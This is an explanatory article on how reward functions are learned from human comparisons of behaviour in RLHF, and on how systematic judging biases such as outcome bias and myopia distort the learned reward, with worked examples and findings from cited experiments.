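# Systematic human biases in judging behaviour, and learning rewards from biased judgements

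## How a reward function is learned from people's judgements of behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a number after each step and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. A designer has to supply the rule that produces the numbers, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write it. A good backflip, for example, is hard to define in terms of joint angles, although almost anyone can tell which of two attempts went better. In RLHF, people compare pieces of behaviour, an algorithm works out a scoring rule that would account for their comparisons, and the system then trains on the scores.

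To infer a reward function from people's comparisons of behaviour, an algorithm needs an assumption about how people judge. It usually assumes that they add up the good and the bad in what they have seen, with occasional random errors. This assumption is doubtful because people let the result influence their view of the decision, give extra weight to what happened last or most intensely, and mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. If the algorithm takes such judgements at face value, it builds these biases into the reward function.

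### Segments, rewards and comparisons

At each time step, the system is in some *state* (such as the position of a robot's limbs or the picture on a game screen) and takes an *action*. A *segment*, or clip, is a short run of consecutive states and actions that a person judges. A *reward function* gives each step a number for how good it is, and the *partial return* of a segment is the sum of those numbers over its steps. The judge sees only the behaviour, not the rewards, and the algorithm has to find the reward function from the judgements.

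An example with two four-step segments is enough for most purposes. Segment A has step rewards (2, 2, 2, 2) and might show a delivery robot making steady progress. In segment B, which has step rewards (0, 6, −2, 3), the robot stands idle, takes an excellent short cut, knocks over a flowerpot and finishes well. The partial returns are 8 for A and 7 for B, so A is slightly better if the segments are judged by the sum of their rewards.

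*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that comparisons of this kind could train deep neural networks. The algorithm repeats a loop in which the robot acts, people compare clips of what it did, a neural network fits a reward function to the comparisons so far, and the robot trains on that reward and produces new clips. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to judge each pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

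### Fitting the reward

The fitting step needs a *preference model*, a formula that turns a reward function into the probability that a person prefers one segment to another. The standard choice is the Boltzmann model, which for pairs also goes by the name Bradley–Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(sum A − sum B)))

Here sum A and sum B are the partial returns, exp is the exponential function, and β, the *rationality parameter*, sets how reliably the judge picks the better segment. In the running example, sum A exceeds sum B by 1. At β = 1, the judge picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. At β = 3, the probability is 95%. At β = 0, the judge is equally likely to pick either segment, and as β grows, the probability of picking the better one approaches 100%. Christiano and colleagues compare the rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts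 how often one beats the other.

One can derive the formula by assuming that the judge sees each partial return with random noise added and picks whichever looks larger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the Boltzmann model. The model therefore allows for human error, but only error that favours neither option.

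Doubling β has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling every reward, so we can't distinguish a careful judge from one who faces larger reward differences using comparisons alone. Researchers therefore usually set β to 1, and many papers leave it out, so the scale of the learned rewards also reflects how careful the judge is. The zero point is arbitrary too, because adding 5 to every step reward raises both sums by 20 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A learned reward therefore carries information about differences and their relative sizes. A mistaken β can still matter when other assumptions depend on it.

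To choose among candidate reward functions, the algorithm minimises the *cross-entropy loss*:

loss = −Σ [ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

The sum Σ runs over all comparisons in the data. P is the probability, under the candidate reward function, that the judge prefers the first segment of the pair. The verdict y is 1 if the judge chose the first segment, 0 if the second, and ½ for a tie. Suppose the candidate gives segments A and B their true sums. A verdict for A then adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss, and a verdict for B adds −log 0.27 = 1.31. Less probable verdicts add more to the loss, and the algorithm adjusts the rewards to minimise the total. If 73 judges in 100 chose A, the loss for this pair is lowest when A's sum exceeds B's by 1, because the predicted share then equals the observed one.

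A single pair fixes only that gap, so it doesn't show whether A won because of its steady 2s or because of B's flowerpot. The algorithm can divide up the credit because the same reward function has to score every clip, and similar steps appear in other clips alongside different ones.

### Random error and systematic bias

Suppose A's summed reward is 1 higher than B's, and 100 judges compare the two, each following the Boltzmann model with β = 1. About 73% will choose A, give or take 4 percentage points, and the estimated gap between the sums will be 1, give or take 0.23. With 10,000 judges, the margins shrink to 0.4 points and 0.02. Each judge is as unreliable as before, but the share who mistakenly choose B is likely to be closer to the 27% the model predicts.

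Now suppose that every judge counts the last step three times. Each judge then values A at 2 + 2 + 2 + 6 = 12 and B at 0 + 6 − 2 + 9 = 13. With the same amount of random error as before, 73% choose B. An algorithm that assumes plain sums will estimate that B is better by 1, with a margin of 0.23 after 100 judgements and 0.02 after 10,000. The extra data make the estimate more precise, but it is still wrong. Here, a *systematic bias* is an error in the same direction each time, so more data do not average it out.

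Random errors average out completely only if the preference model already allows for them. If unbiased judges hit the wrong key one time in ten, the share for A drops from 73% to 68%, and the estimated gap settles at 0.78 however many judges take part. The estimate still ranks the segments correctly but understates the difference between them. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people slip at some constant rate even when one clip is plainly better. The robotics paper *Residual Reward Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes simulated teachers who waver over close comparisons from those who also get easy ones wrong and so produce labels that no reward function can explain.

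Simulations suggest that reward learning can tolerate random errors when there are many labels, but that noise hurts when there are fewer. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Boltzmann noise altered 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the scaling trend found with clean labels still held, with a slightly looser fit. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested two leading algorithms of the time on simulated teachers with various defects, and both often did poorly when the teacher could give wrong labels. The defects included both random and systematic errors. One teacher flips a tenth of its answers at random, while another, the "myopic" one, always gives more weight to the later steps of the clip.

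Real annotators do not come labelled in this way, and checking whether they agree with one another reveals only the errors they do not share. Ten judges who all give the last step triple weight will still agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies this point to working conditions. Strain that affects annotators independently and in no particular direction behaves like noise and averages out as labels accumulate, but strain that pushes their verdicts the same way over a long period does not average out and can enter the learned reward. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and does not measure the effect.

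Some evidence from real votes suggests that the problem goes beyond noise. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between the answers of two chatbots, and found a cyclic component larger than sampling error would produce. In a cycle, people favour the first option over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. Giving each option a single number cannot reproduce this pattern. Xing attributes such patterns to limited attention, but a cycle by itself shows only that the standard model is wrong somewhere, without identifying the cause.

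### Judges and actors

Much of the research on learning from biased people studies people doing a task rather than judging behaviour. It belongs to *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm infers what reward someone was pursuing from how they did a task. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) models both settings with one Boltzmann formula, in which a person picks an option from a set with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. A judge's set contains the two clips on the screen, while a demonstrator's contains every course of behaviour they could have produced. Nobody writes that second set down, so the researcher may guess it wrongly.

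An actor has to look ahead and can plan badly or give in to a temptation when it arrives, while a judge looks back on finished behaviour and can misremember it, weigh its parts badly or fail to separate the decision from its result. The *planner* is the rule by which an actor turns a reward function into behaviour, and the *evaluation rule* is the rule by which a judge turns the rewards in a segment into a verdict. Both rules include the person's biases. The same person can have a poor planner and a decent evaluation rule. A chess player who grabs pawns too greedily may see at once, on replaying the game, that taking the pawn lost her the match. Her judgement can also be worse than her play. If she knows that a sensible gamble failed, she may condemn it even though she would have made the same move. One drawback of demonstrations that Kaufmann and colleagues list is that people often do not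 act as they would want a machine to act.

How much a result about actors tells us about judges depends on the kind of result. A mathematical argument applies to both if it assumes only that an unknown rule turns an unknown reward into visible choices. Kaufmann and colleagues accordingly expect some proofs about wrong models of human choice in inverse reinforcement learning to have similar implications for RLHF. Measured biases carry over less reliably. For example, the finding that people put off unpleasant work is good evidence about how they plan, but rather weak evidence about how they would rate a clip of someone else putting it off.

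### Biased by what standard?

Calling a judgement biased presupposes a correct one, and the literature has at least three candidates for it.

The simplest standard for a correct judgement is the summed reward. Lee and colleagues define a "perfectly rational" teacher as one who always prefers the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it, and they treat every departure from this as a flaw. The standard is convenient because a simulator can compute it, but it counts even a consistent preference for the segment with the lower sum as a mistake. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a crash is imminent at the start and the car escapes with a scrape. Only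 the scrape is penalised within the clip, so the car about to crash has the higher sum. Most people would surely prefer the escape, and it seems perverse to call that a bias.

Such people may be considering state value or regret, which the sum leaves out. The *state value* is the reward one can expect from a state onward by acting well, and it is very low for a car about to hit a wall. The *regret* of a segment is how much expected reward its actions gave up compared with the best available actions, so it is zero if the driver acted as well as possible. Knox and colleagues found that a preference model based on regret predicted their subjects' choices better than one based on the sum.

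A second standard for a judgement is the question the judge was asked. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to go only by what they saw. A contractor who marked down the speeding car for a crash still to come would arguably be disobeying those instructions. The instructions were sometimes more specific. For a robot arm reaching for a target, contractors were told to prefer a clip in which the arm stayed at a middling distance throughout to one in which it was near the target half the time and far from it the other half. This preference agrees with the summed reward if the penalty grows with the square of the distance, but not if the penalty is proportional to the distance.

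The wording and the setting change people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught all their subjects the same reward function for a small delivery game, then varied how they asked for comparisons. Showing people each segment's partial return moved their choices towards the sum, and showing them its regret moved their choices towards regret. Training people to compute one quantity or the other also worked within the same game. Changing only the question had a significant effect for some preference models and settings and no effect for others. So even with the rewards held fixed, a judge can give different verdicts depending on what she takes the task to be, and a verdict that is an error under one question may be correct under another, as B is when she is asked which clip contains the single best moment.

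The third standard is what the judge would endorse on reflection. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe human biases as leading to decisions that people would not endorse "upon deeper reflection". They infer from general psychology that short-sightedness and risk aversion are among the biases likely to affect raters. This standard is the closest to what most people mean by bias, but it is the hardest of the three to apply. Kaufmann and colleagues point to psychological work suggesting that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the way a question is asked affects the answer. If so, there may be no settled verdict for reflection to uncover, and a judge might prefer A after one explanation and B after another.

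But a judge might prefer B, hear that A collects more in total, think it over and still prefer B. She is biased according to the first standard, but according to the third she has made no mistake, and the likelier explanation is that 8 and 7 were never the right sums for her. Her choices alone probably could not show which description is correct.

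## Outcome bias and the quality of decisions

Chance can make a sound decision turn out badly or a foolish one turn out well. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision higher when it turns out well than when it turns out badly, even though the person deciding had the same options and information in both cases. People who judge clips have many opportunities to make this mistake, because a clip shows what followed an action but not what else might have followed.

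### Evidence from medical decisions

Baron and Hershey (1988) is the classic demonstration of outcome bias. In the first experiment, 20 students rated the decisions in 15 medical cases, which differed in who made the decision and whether the result was good. Decisions that ended well got higher ratings, even from students who said that outcomes should not count. Each student saw both good and bad outcomes, and some remembered an earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller.

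In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. Each person read only one version of a case about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The versions differed in whether the man or his physician decided to go ahead, and in whether the operation succeeded or failed. Participants had to answer questions about these facts correctly, including the 8% death rate, before they could rate the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

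The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. The corresponding figures in the original experiment were 0.53 and 0.21, though effect sizes from such different designs are hard to compare. Physicians and patients received nearly equal ratings after a success, but physicians received lower ratings after a failure (0.45, against 0.90 for patients).

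The average reader mildly approved of the decision even after a failure. A shift of this size may do little harm on a rating scale, but it could easily decide a forced choice between two clips of similar quality. We can't tell from the experiment whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them, because no group rated the decision without learning the result.

It is also unclear how many of these readers made a mistake by their own standards. When Aiyer and colleagues asked whether one should take the outcome into account, the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Only 44 people said that one should not. They were still biased by that standard, because they gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). The majority may hold a considered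 view that results matter, or they may have been defending a rating they had just given.

A larger repeat supports the basic finding. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a version of the physician's case to 2,058 Americans as part of a long survey. The average rating of the decision was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a failure. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The readers who learned of a success had read that 8% of patients die, while those who learned of a failure had read that 2% do. The lower-rated decision was therefore the safer one, so the comparison probably understates the bias.

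Toubia and colleagues also had a language model answer as each participant would, based on that person's other survey answers. The simulated participants all approved of the operation, and their ratings did not differ significantly between when it succeeded and when it failed. A model that imitates human raters may therefore fail to reproduce this bias, at least when it works from survey answers.

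People also seem to let results affect their ratings of machines. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed two studies in which people searched buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and advised whether to put on protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died in the game. The robot's advice followed a fixed script, so users of the same version got different results only because of their own choices. Users who chose correctly more often rated the robot as more benevolent, agreeing more with statements such as "The robot is concerned about my welfare." Each extra correct choice was associated with a rating 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale in the first study and 0.10 points higher in the second.

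The evidence is only a correlation, and these users' results came from their own choices rather than luck. People who warmed to the robot may have paid more attention and chosen better. The results for the robot's ability and integrity were also mixed. Still, the finding suggests a problem with training systems on ratings collected after use, since part of the rating may reflect how well the user did.

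Judging by results can be reasonable when the judge doesn't know the odds. Gurney and colleagues point out that a good result is fair evidence about an agent if the agent's performance helped to produce it. The readers of the heart case knew the risk was 8%, so a death gave them little further evidence about the decision. An annotator who watches a robot drop a cup usually doesn't know the odds, so the broken cup is some evidence that the grip was careless. The bias is only the extra weight the annotator gives the result beyond what this evidence justifies, and that amount is hard to judge from a clip.

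### Three ways to score a clip

Separating the quality of a decision from luck requires a score for each, and Knox and colleagues give the formulas. The simplest score is the partial return, which counts only the reward received between the first and last frames of a clip.

The next score also considers where the clip starts and ends. Let V(s) be the state value of s, and let r be the reward for a single step from state s to state s′. Over that step, the loss is V(s) − [r + V(s′)], or what the old position was worth minus the reward collected and the worth of the new position. When one adds up these losses over a clip, the values of all the states in between cancel, which leaves:

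deterministic regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the same quantity with the sign reversed and call it the change in expected return. It is positive if the clip went better than one could have expected at the start.

This score still includes luck, because a chance event can make the new position better or worse whatever the merits of the action. To remove luck, one replaces what did happen with the average of what could have happened. Let Q(s, a) be the expected reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Then, summing over the steps of the clip:

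full regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

Full regret is the regret of a segment as defined earlier. The two kinds of regret differ by a sum that one can fairly call luck:

luck = Σ [r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)]

deterministic regret = full regret − luck

Luck averages zero over many repetitions of the same actions. If nothing in the task is random, luck is zero in every clip and the two regrets are equal, which is why the version without the correction has "deterministic" in its name. Each of the three scores gives a preference model when it replaces the summed rewards in the Boltzmann formula. The regrets take a minus sign because less regret is better.

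The scores differ for the two cars near the wall and for a lottery ticket, another example from Knox and colleagues. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 1,000, so buying it loses 1 on average. For the cars, suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. Suppose also that the car about to crash started out safe, and that the other could not have done better than a scrape.

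| Clip | Partial return | Deterministic regret | Full regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket and wins | 998 | −998 | 1 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Buys no ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car about to hit the wall | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The winning ticket scores far better than no ticket under partial return and deterministic regret, but full regret rates buying a ticket as equally unwise whether it wins or loses. In the car example, the car about to crash scores better than the escape under partial return and worse under both forms of regret.

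A judge who uses deterministic regret can therefore have excellent foresight and still be misled by luck. In these terms, outcome bias means letting luck affect a judgement that was supposed to be based on full regret.

### Judging a game without chance

The finding that regret predicts people's choices better than partial return comes from an experiment with a simple game. Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them to play. The player drives a van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either ends the game. Each move costs 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock takes away 1. The subjects learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van themselves, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 comparisons from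 50 people remained.

The average cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. This means the partial-return model typically assigned a probability of about 54% to the choice people made, and the regret model about 57%, so both left a good deal about people's choices unexplained.

Among pairs of routes with the same gap in partial return, people tended to prefer the route that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started. This was the clearest sign that they consider more than the summed reward. With a few dozen comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. Both models did so with the full data, but the partial-return model needed a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected solely for that model. Without that batch,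 it produced driving worse than random moves.

Every move in this game had a fixed result, so luck played no part in any clip. A judge swayed by outcomes would have given the same verdicts as one who considered only the decisions. The study is good evidence that people care where the van is when a clip ends, but it could not test outcome bias, and it gives no reason to think that people discount luck when it is present. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the decision or the outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they use.

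### A gamble that usually pays

Chance outcomes can cause problems even in a one-step task. Suppose a robot can either take a gamble that gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.6 and −4 with probability 0.4, or do nothing and get 0 for certain. The gamble's expected reward is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −1, so the robot should do nothing. Judges compare a clip of the robot gambling with a clip of it doing nothing. They choose according to the Boltzmann model with β = 3, based on the result they see in each clip.

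If the gamble paid off, a judge prefers it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or 95%. If it failed, the probability is 1/(1 + e¹²), or about six in a million. Since 60% of the clips show a win, judges prefer the gamble in 0.6 × 95% = 57% of all comparisons.

If the learner assigns reward to the action, it gives gambling a single value whatever the result. To match the 57% of clips in which judges preferred the gamble, that value has to be about +0.1. The true average is −1, so the learned reward has the wrong sign, and a robot trained on it will gamble at every opportunity. Judges who went by full regret would have preferred the gamble in only 5% of clips, whether it won or lost, and the learner would have recovered the true average of −1.

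A comparison records which clip was better but not by how much. A loss of 4 produces one vote against the gamble, and a loss of 2 would nearly always do the same. The share of votes therefore mostly reflects how often the gamble wins, and this one wins more often than it loses. More careful judges, who have a higher β, make the problem worse. At β = 1, judges make enough mistakes about small wins that the gamble gets only 45% of the votes, and the learned number is −0.2, which is correctly negative but too mild. The learned number becomes positive at a β of about 1.6, and the gamble's share of the votes approaches 60% as β grows.

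The regret model does not correct for outcome bias, because it assumes that judges have already discounted luck. It therefore predicts the same share of votes for a winning gamble as for a losing one. When verdicts depend on the result, the model fits the average of 57% and ranks gambling as the better decision. A model that describes people well in a game without chance may thus be the wrong one to use where chance matters.

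### Crediting the outcome instead

Arguably, these judges made no error. They correctly said that a win is better than nothing and a loss is worse, but the learner treated their judgements of the result as judgements of the action. If the learner attached rewards to outcomes instead, it would infer a reward of +1 for winning, because winning clips beat doing nothing 95% of the time, and −4 for losing, because losing clips did so only six times in a million. With a 60% chance of winning, the average would be −1, which is correct. The learner might not need to be given the odds, since a robot that practises the gamble will win and lose at the true rates.

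The reply is right that outcome judgements do no harm if the judges report only outcomes, the reward function can tell a win from a loss, and the training reproduces the real odds. Those conditions are fairly demanding, and the arithmetic also leaves out how hard it is to learn the size of the loss. The learner would need millions of comparisons to estimate the loss of −4, because it has to estimate how often judges mistakenly prefer a losing gamble. It would need far fewer to learn that the gamble is bad, which is true for any loss worse than −1.5. About 270 unanimous votes against losing clips would rule out anything milder at the usual 5% level.

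But this inference works only if the judges' mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. If judges never erred, losing clips would get no votes whether the loss was 1 or 1,000, and knowing the odds would not help. Longer clips could supply the missing information if judges add up what they see. If they prefer a clip with five wins and one loss to doing nothing, but reject one with three wins and one loss, the loss must be between three and five times the size of a win.

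Real judges probably mix the two standards. Readers of the heart case rated the decision lower after a failure but still approved of it, so they seem to have considered both the decision and its result. Suppose a judge values a clip by subtracting its full regret and adding half its luck. The gamble has a regret of 1. A win is 2 better than the gamble's average and a loss is 3 worse, so the judge values a win at −1 + 1 = 0 and a loss at −1 − 1.5 = −2.5. A learner that attaches rewards to outcomes will treat these as the true values of winning and losing.

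The learner will still value this gamble correctly, because 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 2.5 = −1. Luck averages zero, so the mean is correct however much luck affects the judgements. But the learned values of the individual outcomes are wrong, which matters when the odds change. If the gamble won 90% of the time, its true average would be 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5, and the robot should take it. The learned values give −0.25, so the robot would refuse. A judge with no outcome bias would mislead this learner even more, by valuing a win and a loss equally at −1. The learner needs to know how much luck affects the judgements, and neither a pure outcome model nor a pure regret model includes a parameter for this.

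### What regret judgements would settle

Knox and colleagues prove that if judges did compare clips by full regret, their judgements would be enough to identify the best behaviour. Given unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips, the best actions under any reward function that fits the comparisons as well as possible would also be best under the true one.

The proof starts from the fact that full regret is never negative, and is zero exactly when every action in a clip was the best available. The clips that rank highest in the comparisons are therefore those that contain only best actions. Since the data include every clip, the highest-ranked clips show the best actions in each state. Any reward function that reproduces the comparisons must rank the same clips highest, so it must also make the same actions best. The proof still holds if the judges make random errors, as long as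 they choose the clip with less regret more than half the time.

Partial return offers no such guarantee. In one counterexample, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one has equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11, which makes the average +0.5, but not if the win is 9, which makes it −0.5. In both cases, a judge who compares summed rewards without error ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss third, so no number of judgements can show whether the robot should take the risk. A judge who goes by full regret prefers both risky clips, the win and the loss, to the safe one when the win is 11, and prefers the safe clip to both when it is 9.

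Economists have long recognised that someone's ranking of guaranteed outcomes shows which are better but not by how much, and that finding out how much requires choices between gambles. A regret judge in effect compares gambles, because full regret depends on everything an action might have led to.

Partial return can also fail when the task involves no chance. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, which can affect what the robot should do if its actions determine when the task ends. For example, a robot will hurry to its goal if it loses 1 per step, but stay away from it if it gains 1 per step.

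These results concern ideal judges, and each model is fitted to judgements from judges who follow it. To judge by full regret, a person has to know the best action in every state, which includes knowing the odds of each possible outcome. This is hard for someone watching a short clip of an unfamiliar task, and people who misjudge probabilities will also misjudge regret. The theorem is a reason to want regret judgements if they can be obtained, but it does not show that anyone judges this way.

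### Steering judges towards the decision

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer judges, and their results give some idea of how easy it is to obtain such judgements. The table shows the percentage of choices that matched the intended score, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the score beside each clip | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
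| Training in the same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then judging a new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changing only the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Without training, people's judgements already fit regret better than partial return, so there was less room to move them towards it. People also found regret the more natural rule. On a seven-point scale of how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, those trained on regret averaged 6.3 and those trained on partial return 4.2. But regret is harder to work out, and people who learned it in one game did not follow it any more closely in another. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference either. The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten.

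These four experiments used games without chance. A fifth added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one is wise when the van is far from its destination and unwise when it is close, so a good decision can end badly, or a bad one well, and outcome bias could appear. Deterministic regret, which includes luck, matched 67.8% of the choices of people who received a neutral question, and full regret matched 65.9%. With ten people, that gap is too small to tell which of the two they were using.

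Asking about decision-making did not help here either. The full-regret model matched 61.2% of people's choices under that question, though the drop was not significant. A different question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it made the full-regret model fit significantly better. The wording matters, but the researchers could not predict its effect.

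They propose collecting outcome judgements and decision judgements separately, and letting the algorithm learn from both. It would learn from outcome judgements that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from decision judgements that buying a ticket is a mistake. This approach seems right, but it requires judges who can keep the two questions separate, and the heart case suggests that many can't.

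Training might reduce outcome bias more than changing the wording would, although nobody in these experiments was trained for a game with chance. The existing lessons would need to change first, because they taught people to add the score so far to the most the van could still earn. That sum gives the right answer when every move has a fixed result, but in the game with tunnels, people using it would mistake a lucky exit for a good decision.

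## Myopia and what lies beyond the clip

The people who learned to add the van's score so far to what it could still earn were considering what could happen after the clip ended. A judge who doesn't look far enough ahead is *myopic*. Researchers use the word for at least four different problems, and fixing one may not fix another.

### Four kinds of myopia

Suppose a course of behaviour earns a reward at each step. Under *steep discounting*, the judge multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The task may also discount later rewards, so she is myopic only if her γ is lower than the task's. Under *hyperbolic discounting*, the judge divides a reward that comes after t steps by 1 + kt, so its value falls fast at first and then more slowly. A judge with a *short planning horizon* counts the first h steps in full and ignores the rest. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021),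 in *Human irrationality*, define all three for simulated people choosing their own actions, by altering a rational planner's calculation.

A judge may also be short-sighted because of *unseen consequences*. If a clip has only T steps, even a far-sighted judge can add up only the first T rewards. The formula is the same as for a short horizon, but whoever cut the clip chose the cut-off. A longer clip would help this judge, but not one who considers only h steps.

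The table applies each formula to the two segments from earlier, A with rewards (2, 2, 2, 2) and B with (0, 6, −2, 3).

| Kind of myopia | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Σ rₜ | 8 | 7 |
| Steep discounting, γ = 0.5 | Σ γᵗ rₜ | 3.75 | 2.88 |
| Hyperbolic discounting, k = 0.2 per step | Σ rₜ / (1 + kt) | 6.35 | 5.45 |
| Short horizon, h = 2 | Σ rₜ for t < h | 4 | 6 |
| Unseen consequences, T = 2 | Σ rₜ for t < T | 4 | 6 |

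A scores higher than B at every discount factor. But a judge who looks only two steps ahead prefers B, because she counts the short cut and not the flowerpot. With a three-step horizon, she prefers A again. So even if we know that a judge is myopic, we can't predict her verdict without knowing whether she discounts later steps or ignores everything past a horizon, and how long that horizon is.

All these formulas give little weight to the distant future. Someone judging a finished clip may instead give little weight to its earliest moments, like the simulated teacher that Lee and colleagues labelled "myopic".

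### Preferences that reverse

For a single reward, *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* gives the hyperbolic formula as

value = amount / (1 + kD)

where D is the delay. Suppose k is 0.2 per day. Then 100 now is worth 100, and 110 tomorrow is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7, so the person takes the 100. If both payments are a month further off, 100 in 30 days is worth 100/7 = 14.3 and 110 in 31 days is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3, so the person prefers to wait. The two options tie when the smaller payment is five days away and each is worth 50. Someone who plans to wait will therefore change their mind in the last five days, although the amounts and dates are the same as before.

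Steep discounting can't produce this reversal. With a constant factor γ per day, the person waits for the 110 if γ is above 100/110, or about 0.91, whether the choice concerns tomorrow or next month. Under the hyperbolic formula, an extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by 17% at the start but only 3% a month later.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) uses the same choice to introduce two kinds of simulated people. The "naive" kind heads for a large reward but comes near a small one on the way, gives in and stays there. The "sophisticated" kind foresees the temptation and avoids it by taking a longer, more dangerous route. An algorithm that assumed both were rational would probably infer that the naive kind prefers the small reward to the large one and that the sophisticated kind dislikes the small one.

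Real people sometimes reverse their choices in this way. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes an experiment by Read and Van Leeuwen in which people chose a healthy snack more often when choosing a week ahead than when choosing for right away. The review also lists several later studies that dispute whether hyperbolic discounting explains such reversals.

### A judge without temptation

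In the snack experiment, people were choosing snacks for themselves that they could eat immediately. A judge who compares two finished clips of a robot receives neither clip's reward, so there is no immediate temptation to resist. Discounting of this kind would also have no noticeable effect on judgements of clips as short as those in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, because at k = 0.2 per day, a reward two seconds away loses about five millionths of its value. It could matter when people rate behaviour whose effects take weeks to appear, such as financial advice.

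The closest evidence comes from people choosing for others. The review *Intertemporal prosocial behavior* describes an experiment in which people divided paid work over three weeks. They overweighted immediate rewards when they chose for themselves, but not when they chose for others. Ziegler and Tunney (2012), in *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are*, asked participants what relatives and strangers ought to choose, for example between $500 now and $1,000 next week. Participants were more patient on behalf of more distant people.

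Other results point the opposite way. In *Other People's Money*, 41 people chose the later payment 80% of the time for themselves and 75% of the time for others. In *Standing in Your Peer's Shoes Hurts Your Feats*, people became more impatient when they took a peer's point of view. That paper suggests that differences in the question asked may explain the disagreement. People may recommend self-control when asked what someone *should* choose, but expect impulsiveness when asked what a peer would advise. If so, the wording of a comparison could affect how patient a judge appears.

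A judge who feels no temptation might still show the hyperbolic pattern. In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) had people value immediate payments that required the same sort of arithmetic as delayed ones. The pattern was nearly identical, and it was stronger when the researchers made the problems more complex. They conclude that much of what looks like impatience comes from mistakes in a difficult calculation. Working out what a robot's position will be worth after a long chain of events takes a similar calculation, so a judge might undervalue distant consequences without being impatient. Showing her those consequences more clearly would probably help more than appealing to her patience.

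None of these experiments asked people to compare clips, so applying their findings about choices to judgements remains a guess. Unseen consequences look like the more serious problem for judges of short clips, because no clip shows what happens after it ends.

### Counting the last state

A judge who cares about what comes after a clip needs some estimate of what its last state is worth. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people score clips by the *bootstrapped return*:

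bootstrapped return = partial return + V(end)

This is the bracketed term in the earlier formula for deterministic regret, except that V is now the reward the judge *expects* after the clip, and she may be wrong. Like deterministic regret, this score includes any luck within the clip.

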